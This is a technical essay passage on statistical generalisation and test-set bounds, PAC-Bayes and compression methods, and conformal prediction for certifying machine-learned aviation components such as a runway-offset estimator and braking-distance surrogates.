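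Sample compression bounds use a different measure of simplicity, the number of training examples needed to rebuild the finished model. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ examples are enough. The other $n - k$ had no direct influence on the model and can serve as a kind of test set. But the algorithm saw them when it chose which $k$ to keep, so the bound has to allow for every way of choosing $k$ examples out of $n$.

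Few algorithms produce such models naturally, but Pick-to-Learn, introduced by Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, can turn almost any training method into one that does. It tests an initial model on all the data, adds the example with the largest loss to a subset, retrains on the subset alone, and repeats until the model is good enough on the remaining examples.

This procedure has a property called preference, which means that removing any of the unselected examples would not change the subset it selects. The property allows a much better bound. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that the best known bound for such procedures cannot be improved without further assumptions, by constructing a case in which it fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ.

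The result suits regression unusually well because it limits the probability that a new example would change the selected subset. Suppose Pick-to-Learn stops only when the runway model is within 5 m on every remaining picture. A new picture with a larger error would then join the subset, so the probability of an error above 5 m is at most the probability that the subset changes. If 100 pictures out of 10,000 are enough to build the model, solving the equation in Paccagnan and Tirlea's paper with δ = 0.0001 gives a limit of about 1.5%. Counting subsets without using preference gives 5.6%. The limit would be 0.12% even if no pictures were needed to build the model, so 10,000 examples are far too few to support a very small failure probability with this method.

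### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in 1998, replace the count of models with a distance between two probability distributions. Before seeing the data, the developers choose a prior $P$ over the family, for example a Gaussian distribution for each weight centred on its starting value. After training they have a posterior $Q$, perhaps Gaussians centred on the trained weights. To make a prediction, they draw a model at random from $Q$. With confidence 1 − δ, for every possible choice of $Q$,

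$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat{R}_D(h)] + B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

- The left side is the expected error of a randomly drawn model $h$, averaged over the draw.
- The first term on the right is the training error, averaged in the same way.
- $B$ is the range of the loss, from its smallest possible value to its largest.
- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior.
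- The logarithm is the price of confidence, and it grows very slowly as δ shrinks.

With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.0001 and a loss between 0 and 1, the square-root term is 0.027 for a divergence of zero, 0.076 for 100 and 0.23 for 1,000. The number of parameters does not appear in this term, which depends instead on how precisely the data had to determine them. For Gaussians of equal spread, the divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by twice the variance, so noisier weights make the term smaller, but they also make predictions worse. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to the weights of an image classifier, and its accuracy fell to 67%.

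Developers can reduce the divergence by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues used 60 to 70% of one data set to train the prior. The divergence fell to about 1.6, and the randomised network had a bound of 14.0% and a test error of 11.3%. Nearly all the learning had taken place before the PAC-Bayes step, so the tight bound is not clearly a success for the theory. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes this criticism, arguing that on harder image tasks the approach becomes equivalent to an ordinary split into training and test data, with extra complexity. It also describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from such a split.

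### Squared error has no upper limit

The factor $B$ causes no problem for a classifier, because its error rate lies between 0 and 1. But squared error can be arbitrarily large, so $B$ is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound. There are two main ways around this.

The first is to force the loss into a finite range. Suppose the runway is 60 m wide, the aircraft never leaves it, and the developers clip the model's output to ±30 m. No error can then exceed 60 m, so $B$ is 3,600 m². With 10,000 examples and a divergence of zero, the square-root term adds 97 m² to the measured loss of 0.8 m². A version of the inequality that is tighter when the measured loss is a small part of its range lowers the bound to about 8 m². By Markov's inequality, that would still allow errors of 5 m or more on nearly a third of pictures.

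The second is to assume that very large errors are rare. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) describes a common strategy of cutting the loss off at some level, applying a standard bound to what remains, and adding a separate term for the part above the cut. That term requires an assumption about the loss's moments, which are the averages of its powers. The stronger the assumption, the faster the bound improves with more data. In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) obtained a rate that is 1/√n when only the second moment is bounded and approaches 1/n as the loss gets closer to being bounded.

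For squared error, the second moment of the loss is the average fourth power of the error. It must be finite, and simple versions of the bound require someone to supply a number for it. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) gives one such version, in which that number must hold for every model in the family.

This is a serious weakness for a safety claim, because the assumption concerns the errors that cause harm. Suppose the runway model has Gaussian errors of about 1 m, except that it is 50 m off on one picture in 20,000. The Gaussian errors contribute about 3 m⁴ to the average fourth power of the error, and the rare ones contribute more than 300 m⁴. A sample of 10,000 pictures would probably contain none of the rare errors, as with the earlier model that failed equally rarely. Developers who estimated the fourth moment from that sample would get a figure about a hundred times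 too small, so the bound would rest on a false assumption. To use the theorem to bound the model's error, they would first need to know how often huge errors occur.

The exceedance rate avoids the problem because its loss is always 0 or 1, so a bound on it needs no assumption about the tail. The rate does not measure how far an error goes beyond the limit, but developers can bound it for several limits, much as the glucose rule sets two.

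### The first useful bounds for neural networks, and the best recent ones

Until 2017, bounds for realistic neural networks were vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy then used PAC-Bayes to obtain an error bound of about 17% for a randomised network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The bound was loose, since the network's test error was about 2.5%, but it was not vacuous, since random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues lowered the bound to 2.3% in 2021.

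Those bounds cover randomised networks. Recent work has concentrated on ordinary, deterministic ones, and two papers from 2026 have the strongest results. Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler model whose error is easy to bound. They then measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled examples kept out of training, and add a bound on that rate to the simpler model's error bound.

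Göring and colleagues use the list of numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final layer. A simple rule classifies a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar lists. Their bound adds the rule's error on held-out images, how often the rule disagrees with a network trained without those images, and how often that network disagrees with the final one.

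| Data set | Source | Test error | Bound | Model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Dziugaite and Roy | 2.5% | 17% | Randomised network |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 1.4% | 2.3% | Randomised network |
| MNIST | Bazinet and colleagues | 0.5% | 1.8% | Ordinary network |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | 0.6% | 2.6% | Ordinary network |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% | Ordinary network |
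| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% | Ordinary network |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% | Ordinary network |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | Göring and colleagues | 20.9% | 23.1% | Voting rule on a pretrained network |

Progress has been fast. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues published a compression bound of 58% for CIFAR-10. Bounds of a few per cent are also no longer implausible as component requirements, given that Pai's sign detector could miss 12.4% of images.

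But the tightest figures depend heavily on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues got 1.8% and 17.4% by training the second model on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest. When they trained it with Pick-to-Learn, whose bound must account for how it selects examples, the figures were 3.9% and 57%. The ImageNet result comes from a test on about 10,000 images that were not used to build the model. Bounds that rely on training data and complexity rather than held-out data have improved much less than the table suggests.

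### Results for regression

All the tasks in that table are classification tasks, and Göring and colleagues leave regression to future work. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes certificates from training samples alone, but only for linear models.

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2024) reports the most informative regression experiments. It adapts Pick-to-Learn to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and tests the adapted method on five public data sets with 827 to 7,751 training examples. The figures are root mean squared errors, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

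| Quantity predicted | Ordinary forest, test error | Pick-to-Learn forest, test error | Bound | Assumed largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output (MW) | 3.59 | 6.31 | 13.69 | 90.6 |
| Body temperature (°C) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 4.26 |
| Aerofoil noise (dB) | 2.10 | 3.90 | 14.19 | 45.13 |
| Parkinson's symptom score | 2.23 | 7.84 | 12.24 | 41.37 |
| Concrete strength (MPa) | 4.70 | 8.48 | 31.68 | 90.63 |

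The bounds are 1.6 to 3.7 times the actual test errors. The paper calls them tight and non-vacuous because they are far below the largest possible error, but that is a low standard for regression. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 6.9 dB on the aerofoil data (the standard deviation of the noise levels) and about 16.7 MPa on the concrete data, each roughly half the bound. In these two cases, the guarantee does not show that the forest predicts better than this baseline.

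The forests were also less accurate. Pick-to-Learn built them from less than 4% of the examples, and their error on the Parkinson's data was three and a half times that of an ordinary forest. A larger subset would improve the predictions but loosen the bound.

All five bounds also depend on an assumed largest error. This assumption is easier to defend for a forest than for a neural network, because a forest's predictions cannot go outside the range of its training values, but the true values in use can.

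### Whether these bounds can ever be tight

There are mathematical reasons to doubt that better proofs will solve the problem for overparameterised models, which can fit their training data in many different ways.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's thesis, constructs classification problems in which uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound even though gradient descent, the standard training method, finds a model with a very low test error. The model's decision boundary is simple overall but has tiny irregularities that depend on the training examples. For each trained model, there is another plausible-looking data set that the model misclassifies because of these irregularities. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every combination of model and data set, including these, so it has to be loose. This remains true even if the family of models considered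 contains only the good ones that training produces. Later work recovered useful uniform convergence bounds in similar problems, but according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), it had to analyse a substitute for the trained model or restrict the problem.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound computed from the training set and the learned model can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions.

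Two worlds could produce the same training pictures with the same true offsets, so that the same algorithm learns the same model in both. The model could be right about every other picture in the first world and wrong about most of them in the second. A formula that uses only the training set and the model must return the same number in both worlds. That number has to be large to be a valid bound in the second world, so it is loose in the first. Letting the formula also depend on the learning algorithm helps only partly, because no bound can be uniformly tight for an algorithm that is accurate on certain distributions.

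One reply is that a safety claim needs only a valid bound that is tight for one model and one set of operating conditions, not one that is tight everywhere. A PAC-Bayes prior, for example, is a guess about what good models look like, and if the guess is wrong, the bound is still true but large. Göring and colleagues' results show the same behaviour for one small network on CIFAR-10, where the bound was 20.1% after pretraining on other photographs and 65.8% with random weights. Gastpar and colleagues stress that their theorems allow other interpretations.

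I find no conflict between the two positions.

The theorems rule out a formula that is tight in every case, but the reply only requires one that is tight in a particular case. Something outside the training set then has to distinguish the two worlds. This can be prior knowledge, which the developers must justify, or examples that the algorithm did not use, which lead to test-set bounds.

### What the bounds are still good for

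Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using generalisation bounds for classifiers directly in the calculation of hazard probabilities. They acknowledged that the bounds of the time were wrong by orders of magnitude. However, one compression bound ranked models in an order that correlated with their ranking by measured error. They therefore suggested using such bounds to choose between candidate models, where only the order matters. The MLEAP Consortium reports negative correlations for some norms, so developers should first check that their chosen measure ranks models correctly on similar tasks.

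These bounds also let developers train on all their data. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) calls this self-certified learning and notes that it would let them select and certify a model without holding any data back. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses the entire data set both to learn and to certify in control problems. This could matter where each example requires a test flight or a patient. It is worthwhile only if the extra training data improve the model enough to make up for the looser bound. In the forest experiments they did not, because the method that used all the data for certification produced less accurate models.

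Bounds on disagreement have a more immediate use in assessing simplified networks. Developers often simplify a trained network to fit on an aircraft's computer, for instance by storing each weight in fewer bits, and EASA asks them to assess the effect (objective LM-06). Bazinet and colleagues used bounds on disagreement to do this for two language models that classify product reviews. With 4-bit weights, they could bound the increase in the error rate at about 2 percentage points, even though the original and simplified versions were both too complex for a useful bound on their own error rates.

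The same reasoning applies to regression. If the simplified runway model differs from the original by more than 0.5 m on at most 1% of pictures, the simplified model's probability of an error above 5 m is at most the original's probability of an error above 4.5 m, plus 1 percentage point. Comparing the models requires pictures from the conditions of use but not the true offsets, which usually cost more to obtain.

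## Bounds computed from errors on held-out test data

The tightest bounds for neural networks are tight mainly because they use examples that the learning algorithm was not trained on. Developers who set aside a whole test set do not need the rest of the theory behind these bounds, because they can treat the test results like a series of coin tosses.

### Why the number of parameters drops out

Training-set bounds need a complexity term because the algorithm chooses the model after seeing the data. If nobody used the test set for training or selection, the model is fixed before the developers run it on the test pictures. The number of errors above τ in $n$ independent pictures then follows a binomial distribution with parameters $n$ and $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model's error on a picture exceeds τ. This holds regardless of how many parameters the model has. *Probably Approximately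 Global Robustness Certification* presents a sampling method for classifiers in which the required number of samples likewise does not depend on the learning algorithm or the size of the input.

Hoeffding's inequality for a single model now applies to the trained network as it stands. Setting $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to δ and solving for $n$ gives the number of test examples:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

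Pai uses this formula for his sign detector, with δ = 10⁻³ and ε = 0.012. This ε is half the margin between the expected miss rate he can tolerate and the lower rate he requires in testing. The logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.60, and dividing it by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,393 independent images after rounding up.

The number of images required is much more sensitive to ε than to δ. Halving ε would quadruple it to about 106,000, while cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion would increase it less than threefold.

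### The exact limit when exceedances are rare

Pai calls his sample size pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution. It must therefore cover the worst case, a coin with $p$ = ½, whose measured rate varies most between samples. The standard deviation of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 50 times smaller at $p$ = 0.0001 than at $p$ = ½.

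Counting exceedances makes the inequality unnecessary, since the binomial distribution gives the answer exactly. If the test produces $k$ exceedances, the upper limit $p_U$ is the exceedance probability at which a result this good or better would have probability δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. For 10,000 test pictures and δ = 0.0001, it compares with the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality as follows:

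| Exceedances | Measured rate | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 5% | 5.9% | 7.1% |

The exact limit is 23 times lower when there are no exceedances, but only modestly lower at an exceedance rate of 5%. The advantage would also be modest for Pai's detector, because his requirement allows a miss rate of up to 10% in testing. Even so, with the exact formula, about 6,600 images would give the same margin, a quarter of his figure.

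### How many predictions without an exceedance?

With no exceedances, the formula reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = \delta$, so $p_U$ is approximately $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of pictures. At 99% confidence, this is about $4.6/n$.

| Exceedance probability to demonstrate | Independent predictions, none above τ | Same claim from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 459 | 23,000 |
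| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 23 billion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Many projects can realistically test a model on 46,000 pictures, but testing on 4.6 billion is realistic only if a computer can generate both the inputs and the true values.

These probabilities are per prediction, whereas aviation objectives are per flight hour. Dalla Corte sketches the conversion for a system in which a single exceedance causes a failure. With $N$ independent predictions an hour, the hourly failure probability is $1-(1-p)^N$. His helicopter system samples its sensors five times a second. If it also makes five predictions a second, $N$ is 18,000, and an objective of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires an exceedance probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Demonstrating that at 99% confidence would take more than 8 billion predictions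 without an exceedance. A vote or filter greatly relaxes the requirement, but only if errors do not cluster in successive predictions.

A model is likely to pass such a test only if its exceedance probability is well below the claimed bound. A model with an exceedance probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ has a 1% chance of getting through 46,000 pictures without an exceedance, as intended. A model ten times better still fails 37% of the time. Developers can improve the better model's chances by deciding in advance to allow one exceedance, though the test then needs about 66,000 pictures. The better model passes this test 86% of the time.

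### Mistaking δ for a failure rate

On 10,000 pictures without an exceedance, a bound with δ = 10⁻⁹ gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the exceedance probability. The small δ means that the team can be almost certain of this limit, but the limit is too weak to show that the model meets the objective for catastrophic failures.

Pai chooses δ = 10⁻³ to be "proportional to the order of magnitude" of the safety objective, but nothing in Hoeffding's inequality connects the two numbers. The objective limits how often the system may fail to confirm a sign, while δ limits how often an unlucky sample would make the detector look better than it is by more than ε.

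A reasonable argument supports choosing δ this way, although Pai does not make it. A model that meets the objective fails on the next sign with at most the permitted probability, and one that does not meet it passes the test with probability at most δ. In either case, the probability that the model passes and then fails on the next sign is at most the larger of these two numbers. By this reasoning, δ should be no larger than Pai's objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which would raise his sample from 26,393 to about 32,000 images. However, the argument covers only one sign. If an inadequate detector passes, every aircraft in the fleet carries it, and its failures continue on every flight until someone notices.

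Dalla Corte lists δ = 0.0001 for every severity under the heading "Safety Objective". His formula correctly uses δ as the probability that the bound fails, and he points out that it indirectly sets a minimum amount of data. This probability is not comparable with the 10⁻⁵ per flight hour allowed for a major failure condition, but the heading could mislead a reader into comparing them and concluding that the requirement is ten times too lenient. The figure to examine is the exceedance rate plus ε, which his requirements allow to reach 5% for a major condition.

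### A braking-distance model shifted upwards

Underestimating an aircraft's braking distance can lead to a runway overrun, while overestimating it may only make a pilot reject a runway that was long enough. Aircraft manufacturers have detailed physical models of braking, but these can need too much memory and computing time to run on board. In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) studied a neural network used as a surrogate, or fast approximation, for such a reference model. They call the surrogate safe at level 1 − ε if it underestimates the reference model's output on at most a fraction ε of inputs from a chosen distribution.

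Their bounds are of the Bernstein type, which take into account that a rare event has a small variance. In a standard version, with $\hat{p}$ for the measured share of underestimates and $p$ for the true one,

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}$$

When underestimates are very rare, the square root is small and the limit falls in proportion to 1/n, as the exact binomial limit does.

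The unmodified networks were far from safe by this definition. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports that a network trained with the ordinary squared error underestimated the distance on about 55% of test inputs. A loss that penalised underestimates more heavily reduced this only to 53%.

The remedy is to add a constant to every prediction, equal to the largest underestimate on a separate held-out calibration set. No prediction on the calibration set is then an underestimate, but this would be true of any network. Because the constant was chosen using the calibration data, the simple bound for a fixed model no longer applies. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta therefore proved a bound that holds for all possible constants at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The proof again uses uniform convergence,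 but over a family with only one adjustable number, so the bound is only slightly looser than the one for a fixed model.

The training set had 544,000 examples, and the calibration and test sets had 181,000 each. After the shift, the measured share of underestimates on the test set was at most 10⁻⁵, or one or two inputs. The guaranteed upper bound on this share was 4 × 10⁻⁴, with δ = 10⁻⁹. This δ happens to equal the hourly objective for catastrophic failures, but the guaranteed limit on the failure probability is 400,000 times higher.

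The shift raised the mean squared error from about 5 to between 94 and 142, so a typical error became four to five times as large. The lowest error after the shift, 94, came from a new loss function that includes an estimate of the later shift. This loss function discourages the occasional large underestimate that would force the developers to raise every other prediction.

For this shift, an exact calculation gives a better guarantee. If at least one of the n calibration examples falls among the share ε of inputs that the unshifted network underestimates most, the shift is large enough to leave at most a share ε of underestimates. The probability that none does is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is also the formula for a test without exceedances, so choosing the shift from the calibration data does not weaken the bound. With 181,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁹, ε is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

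Held-out bounds suit surrogate models unusually well because developers can run the reference model on any input, which lets them draw test inputs independently and obtain the true values without measurement error. The guarantee covers only the network's error relative to the reference model, which may itself differ from real braking. It also depends on the input distribution, and Ducoffe warns that if developers sample uniformly from a domain, the choice of domain determines what the result means. Landings on short, wet runways might occupy less than 0.04% of a very wide domain, and the guarantee could then hold even if the network underestimated every one of them.

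Later work has used related ideas in other settings. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses a learned function that scores how safe a controlled system's state is. It subtracts a calibrated shift from every score, which ensures that at most a chosen share of the states still rated safe are unsafe. Esposito and Picchiami's *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification* certifies a surrogate's accuracy by statistical sampling and tries the method on a model of a water pumping system.

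The Airbus group has moved towards guarantees without a failure probability. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) constructs a network that overestimates the reference everywhere in its domain. This approach is far more conservative. In Ducoffe's comparison on an industrial data set, the root mean squared error was 446, against 3.3 for an ordinary network. The formal methods tutorial *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* also uses braking distance as its running example.

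### "Bounding the Black Box"

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose making a statistical bound a condition for deploying high-risk AI. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate by sampling, which doesn't require access to the network's internals. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable failure probability.

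The calculation uses two existing tools for classifiers. RoMA applies many random disturbances to one image and, for each, records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted distribution to estimate the probability of a misclassification. gRoMA averages these estimates over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average.

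Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system that must detect pedestrians. They require a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, with 99% confidence, but report no measurements. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't do the calculation. The required sample is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated failure probability is zero for every image. A computer processing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. A sharper inequality could fix this defect by reducing the number to about 4.6 billion.

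Other problems would remain:

- The normal curve has to be accurate far beyond the sampled values. In one comparison with an exhaustive count, on a language model whose scores did not pass the normality test, RoMA gave 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That is a good estimate for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times the target of 10⁻⁹.
- gRoMA samples only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. A network that misses 5% of pedestrians in undisturbed images could therefore still pass.
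- The target is per hour, while the bound is per disturbed image, and the paper does not convert one into the other.

The proposal's best feature does not depend on these tools. It makes the authority state an acceptable failure probability publicly and keeps that figure separate from the confidence level, which avoids the confusion over δ. Unfortunately, Levy and Perl use the letter δ for the failure probability and α for the probability that the bound fails. Anyone comparing these sources has to check the symbols each time:

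| Source | Meaning of δ | Meaning of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Pai; Dalla Corte | Probability that the bound fails | Largest gap between measured and expected error |
| Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta | Probability that the bound fails | Probability of an underestimate |
| Levy and Perl | Highest acceptable failure probability | Range of disturbances |
| *Reachability Barrier Networks* | Size of the shift | Probability that a state rated safe is unsafe |

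### Using a test set more than once

Levy and Perl expect developers to retrain and retest a system that fails. If a team submits 20 inadequate versions, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 18%, even with a fresh sample for every test. Dividing the permitted 1% by the number of attempts corrects for this. For 20 attempts, the correction increases the sample needed for an error-free test by about two thirds.

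Reusing the same test pictures can weaken the guarantee considerably, depending on how much the developers learn from each attempt. With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.0001, a single test without exceedances gives an upper limit of 0.09% on the probability of an exceedance. If the team fixes 1,000 candidate models before opening the test set, dividing δ by 1,000 raises the limit only to 0.16%. The same correction works when the team builds its models one after another, provided that it is told only "fail" each time and stops at the first pass. The team then has nothing else to react to, so the sequence of models is in effect fixed in advance.

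Suppose the developers see the number of exceedances, from 0 to 100, after each of 20 attempts. Their last model depends on the first 19 counts, so it could be any of about 101¹⁹ models. Allowing for all of them raises the limit to about 1%, ten times the original figure. If the developers look at the individual pictures that went wrong, no useful correction is available, because they could add a rule for each one.

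Some selection on held-out data is legitimate if the method accounts for it. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) describes the "learn then test" framework, which uses a calibration set to control several risks at once with high confidence. The paper stresses that the framework assumes the calibration and deployment data have the same distribution.

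### Correlated frames

The sample sizes above all assume independent predictions, but successive frames from one flight are not independent. For example, the input to Dalla Corte's helicopter model is the last 12 seconds of sensor data at five samples a second, so consecutive inputs share 59 of their 60 time steps. For ε of one percentage point and his δ of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality requires 49,518 independent observations. That is less than three hours of recording if every input counts as an independent observation, but almost 50,000 runway approaches if each approach counts as one. Dalla Corte requires the observations to be independent and recommends analysing how errors correlate over time, but does not say how to count independent ones.

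Survey statisticians use a formula that gives a figure between these extremes. If each landing contributes $m$ frames, and the outcomes of two frames from the same landing have correlation ρ, then $n$ frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 10,000 frames from ten landings and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is about 99. This describes the variance of the measured rate and does not provide a guaranteed limit. It also requires an estimate of ρ, which is hard to obtain when exceedances hardly ever occur.

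Garnier and Langhendries (2020), in *Concentration inequalities for non-causal random fields*, prove a Hoeffding-type inequality for data in which each point depends on its neighbours. Inequalities for dependent data generally need an assumption about how quickly the dependence fades, and the developers would have to justify that assumption for their own recordings.

A simpler solution is to treat each landing as one test. The developers count a landing as failed if any estimate during it exceeds τ, and apply the binomial formula to landings. This gives a failure probability per operation, which is closer to how safety requirements are stated. However, a claim of 10⁻⁴ then requires 46,000 landings. They also need to be spread over many airports and seasons, because landings at one airport on the same afternoon share the same light and paint.

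### Errors in the true values

A test compares the model's estimate with a record of the true value, and that record has its own error. This error hardly matters if τ is much larger, but it can dominate the result if the two are similar in size.

Suppose the runway model has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the positioning equipment that supplies the true offsets has independent Gaussian errors of the same size. The measured difference then has a standard deviation of 1.4 m. It exceeds 5 m about 4 times in 10,000, although the model's own error exceeds 5 m only about 6 times in 10 million. A test on 46,000 pictures would show about 19 exceedances, nearly all caused by the two errors combining, so the team could not demonstrate an exceedance rate of 10⁻⁴.

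Independent label errors usually make a good model look worse. Label errors that the model shares are more dangerous because they hide its failures. If the labellers and the model both mistake the same painted line for the centreline, the recorded error is close to zero while the aircraft is several metres off.

Developers often respond to an exceedance by rechecking the label, and remove the exceedance if the label was wrong. This biases the result unless they also recheck a random sample of the pictures that passed, because some of those may have passed only because their labels were wrong.

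### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Counting exceedances uses very little of the data. An error of 4.9 m and an error of 0.1 m both count as successes, although a model that often comes close to the 5 m limit is clearly more worrying. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, uses the sizes of the largest errors to estimate how often still larger ones occur. For a wide class of distributions, errors beyond a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

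$$\Pr(|e|>u+z \,\mid\, |e|>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The parameter σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, very large errors are relatively common. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential decay, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible error.

A test of the Gaussian runway model on 46,000 pictures would produce about 124 errors above 3 m, exceeding it by 0.28 m on average. Keeping that average fixed, the estimated probability of an error above 5 m depends on ξ as follows:

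| Shape ξ | Estimated exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The true value is 6 × 10⁻⁷. All three estimates are well below the 10⁻⁴ that the same test could support by counting, so the potential gain is large. But the estimates differ by a factor of almost 200, and the standard error of ξ with 124 large errors is about 0.09, so these cases can barely be distinguished from the data. A cautious team would have to use the upper end of the range.

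The method also assumes that errors above 5 m arise in the same way as errors between 3 m and 5 m. This is plausible if errors grow gradually with something like camera noise or distance. It is false for the earlier example of a model that is 50 m off on one picture in 20,000. There is a 10% chance that 46,000 pictures include none of those failures. In that case, the fitted curve would give an exceedance probability of around one in a million, when the real figure is 50 times higher.

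## Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage

A held-out test starts from an error limit and bounds how often the model exceeds it. With conformal prediction, developers instead choose how often the true value may fall outside a prediction interval, and the method calculates the margin to put on either side of each prediction to form that interval. The interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value.

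### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version needs a trained model and a calibration set of $n$ examples that played no part in training. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the steps for regression:

1. Choose the permitted miss rate α, such as 1% for 99% coverage.
2. Calculate the absolute error on each calibration example and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
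3. Take the error in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it $q$.
4. For each new input $x$, give the interval from $f(x)-q$ to $f(x)+q$.

With 999 calibration errors from the runway model and a 99% target, $q$ is the 990th smallest error. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, $q$ will be about 2.6 m. An estimate of 1.2 m to the right of the centreline then becomes an interval from 1.4 m left to 3.8 m right.

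The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the 999 calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all the errors. It is no larger than $q$ if it is among the lowest 990, which happens with probability 99%. The proof does not depend on the network's size or the shape of the error distribution.

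The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new example. With only 98 calibration errors, a 99% target would require the 99th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinite. A finite interval requires at least 99 errors for a 99% target, 9,999 for 99.99%, and almost a billion for a miss rate of 10⁻⁹.

### Comparing the interval with the error limit

This guarantee is closer to a safety requirement than a bound on average error is, because it concerns the size of the error on an individual prediction. The two runway models had the same mean squared error, but the Gaussian model gets a margin of about 2.6 m, while the lapsing model, which is 5 m off on 4% of pictures, gets a margin of 5 m. With a 95% target (α = 0.05), however, the lapsing model would usually get a margin of zero, because its lapses fit within the permitted 5%.

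Suppose the developers fix α at 1% and accept the model only if $q$ is at most τ. If an accepted model's prediction is wrong by more than τ, the true value lies outside the prediction interval. The probability that the developers accept the model and its next prediction is wrong by more than τ is therefore at most 1%.

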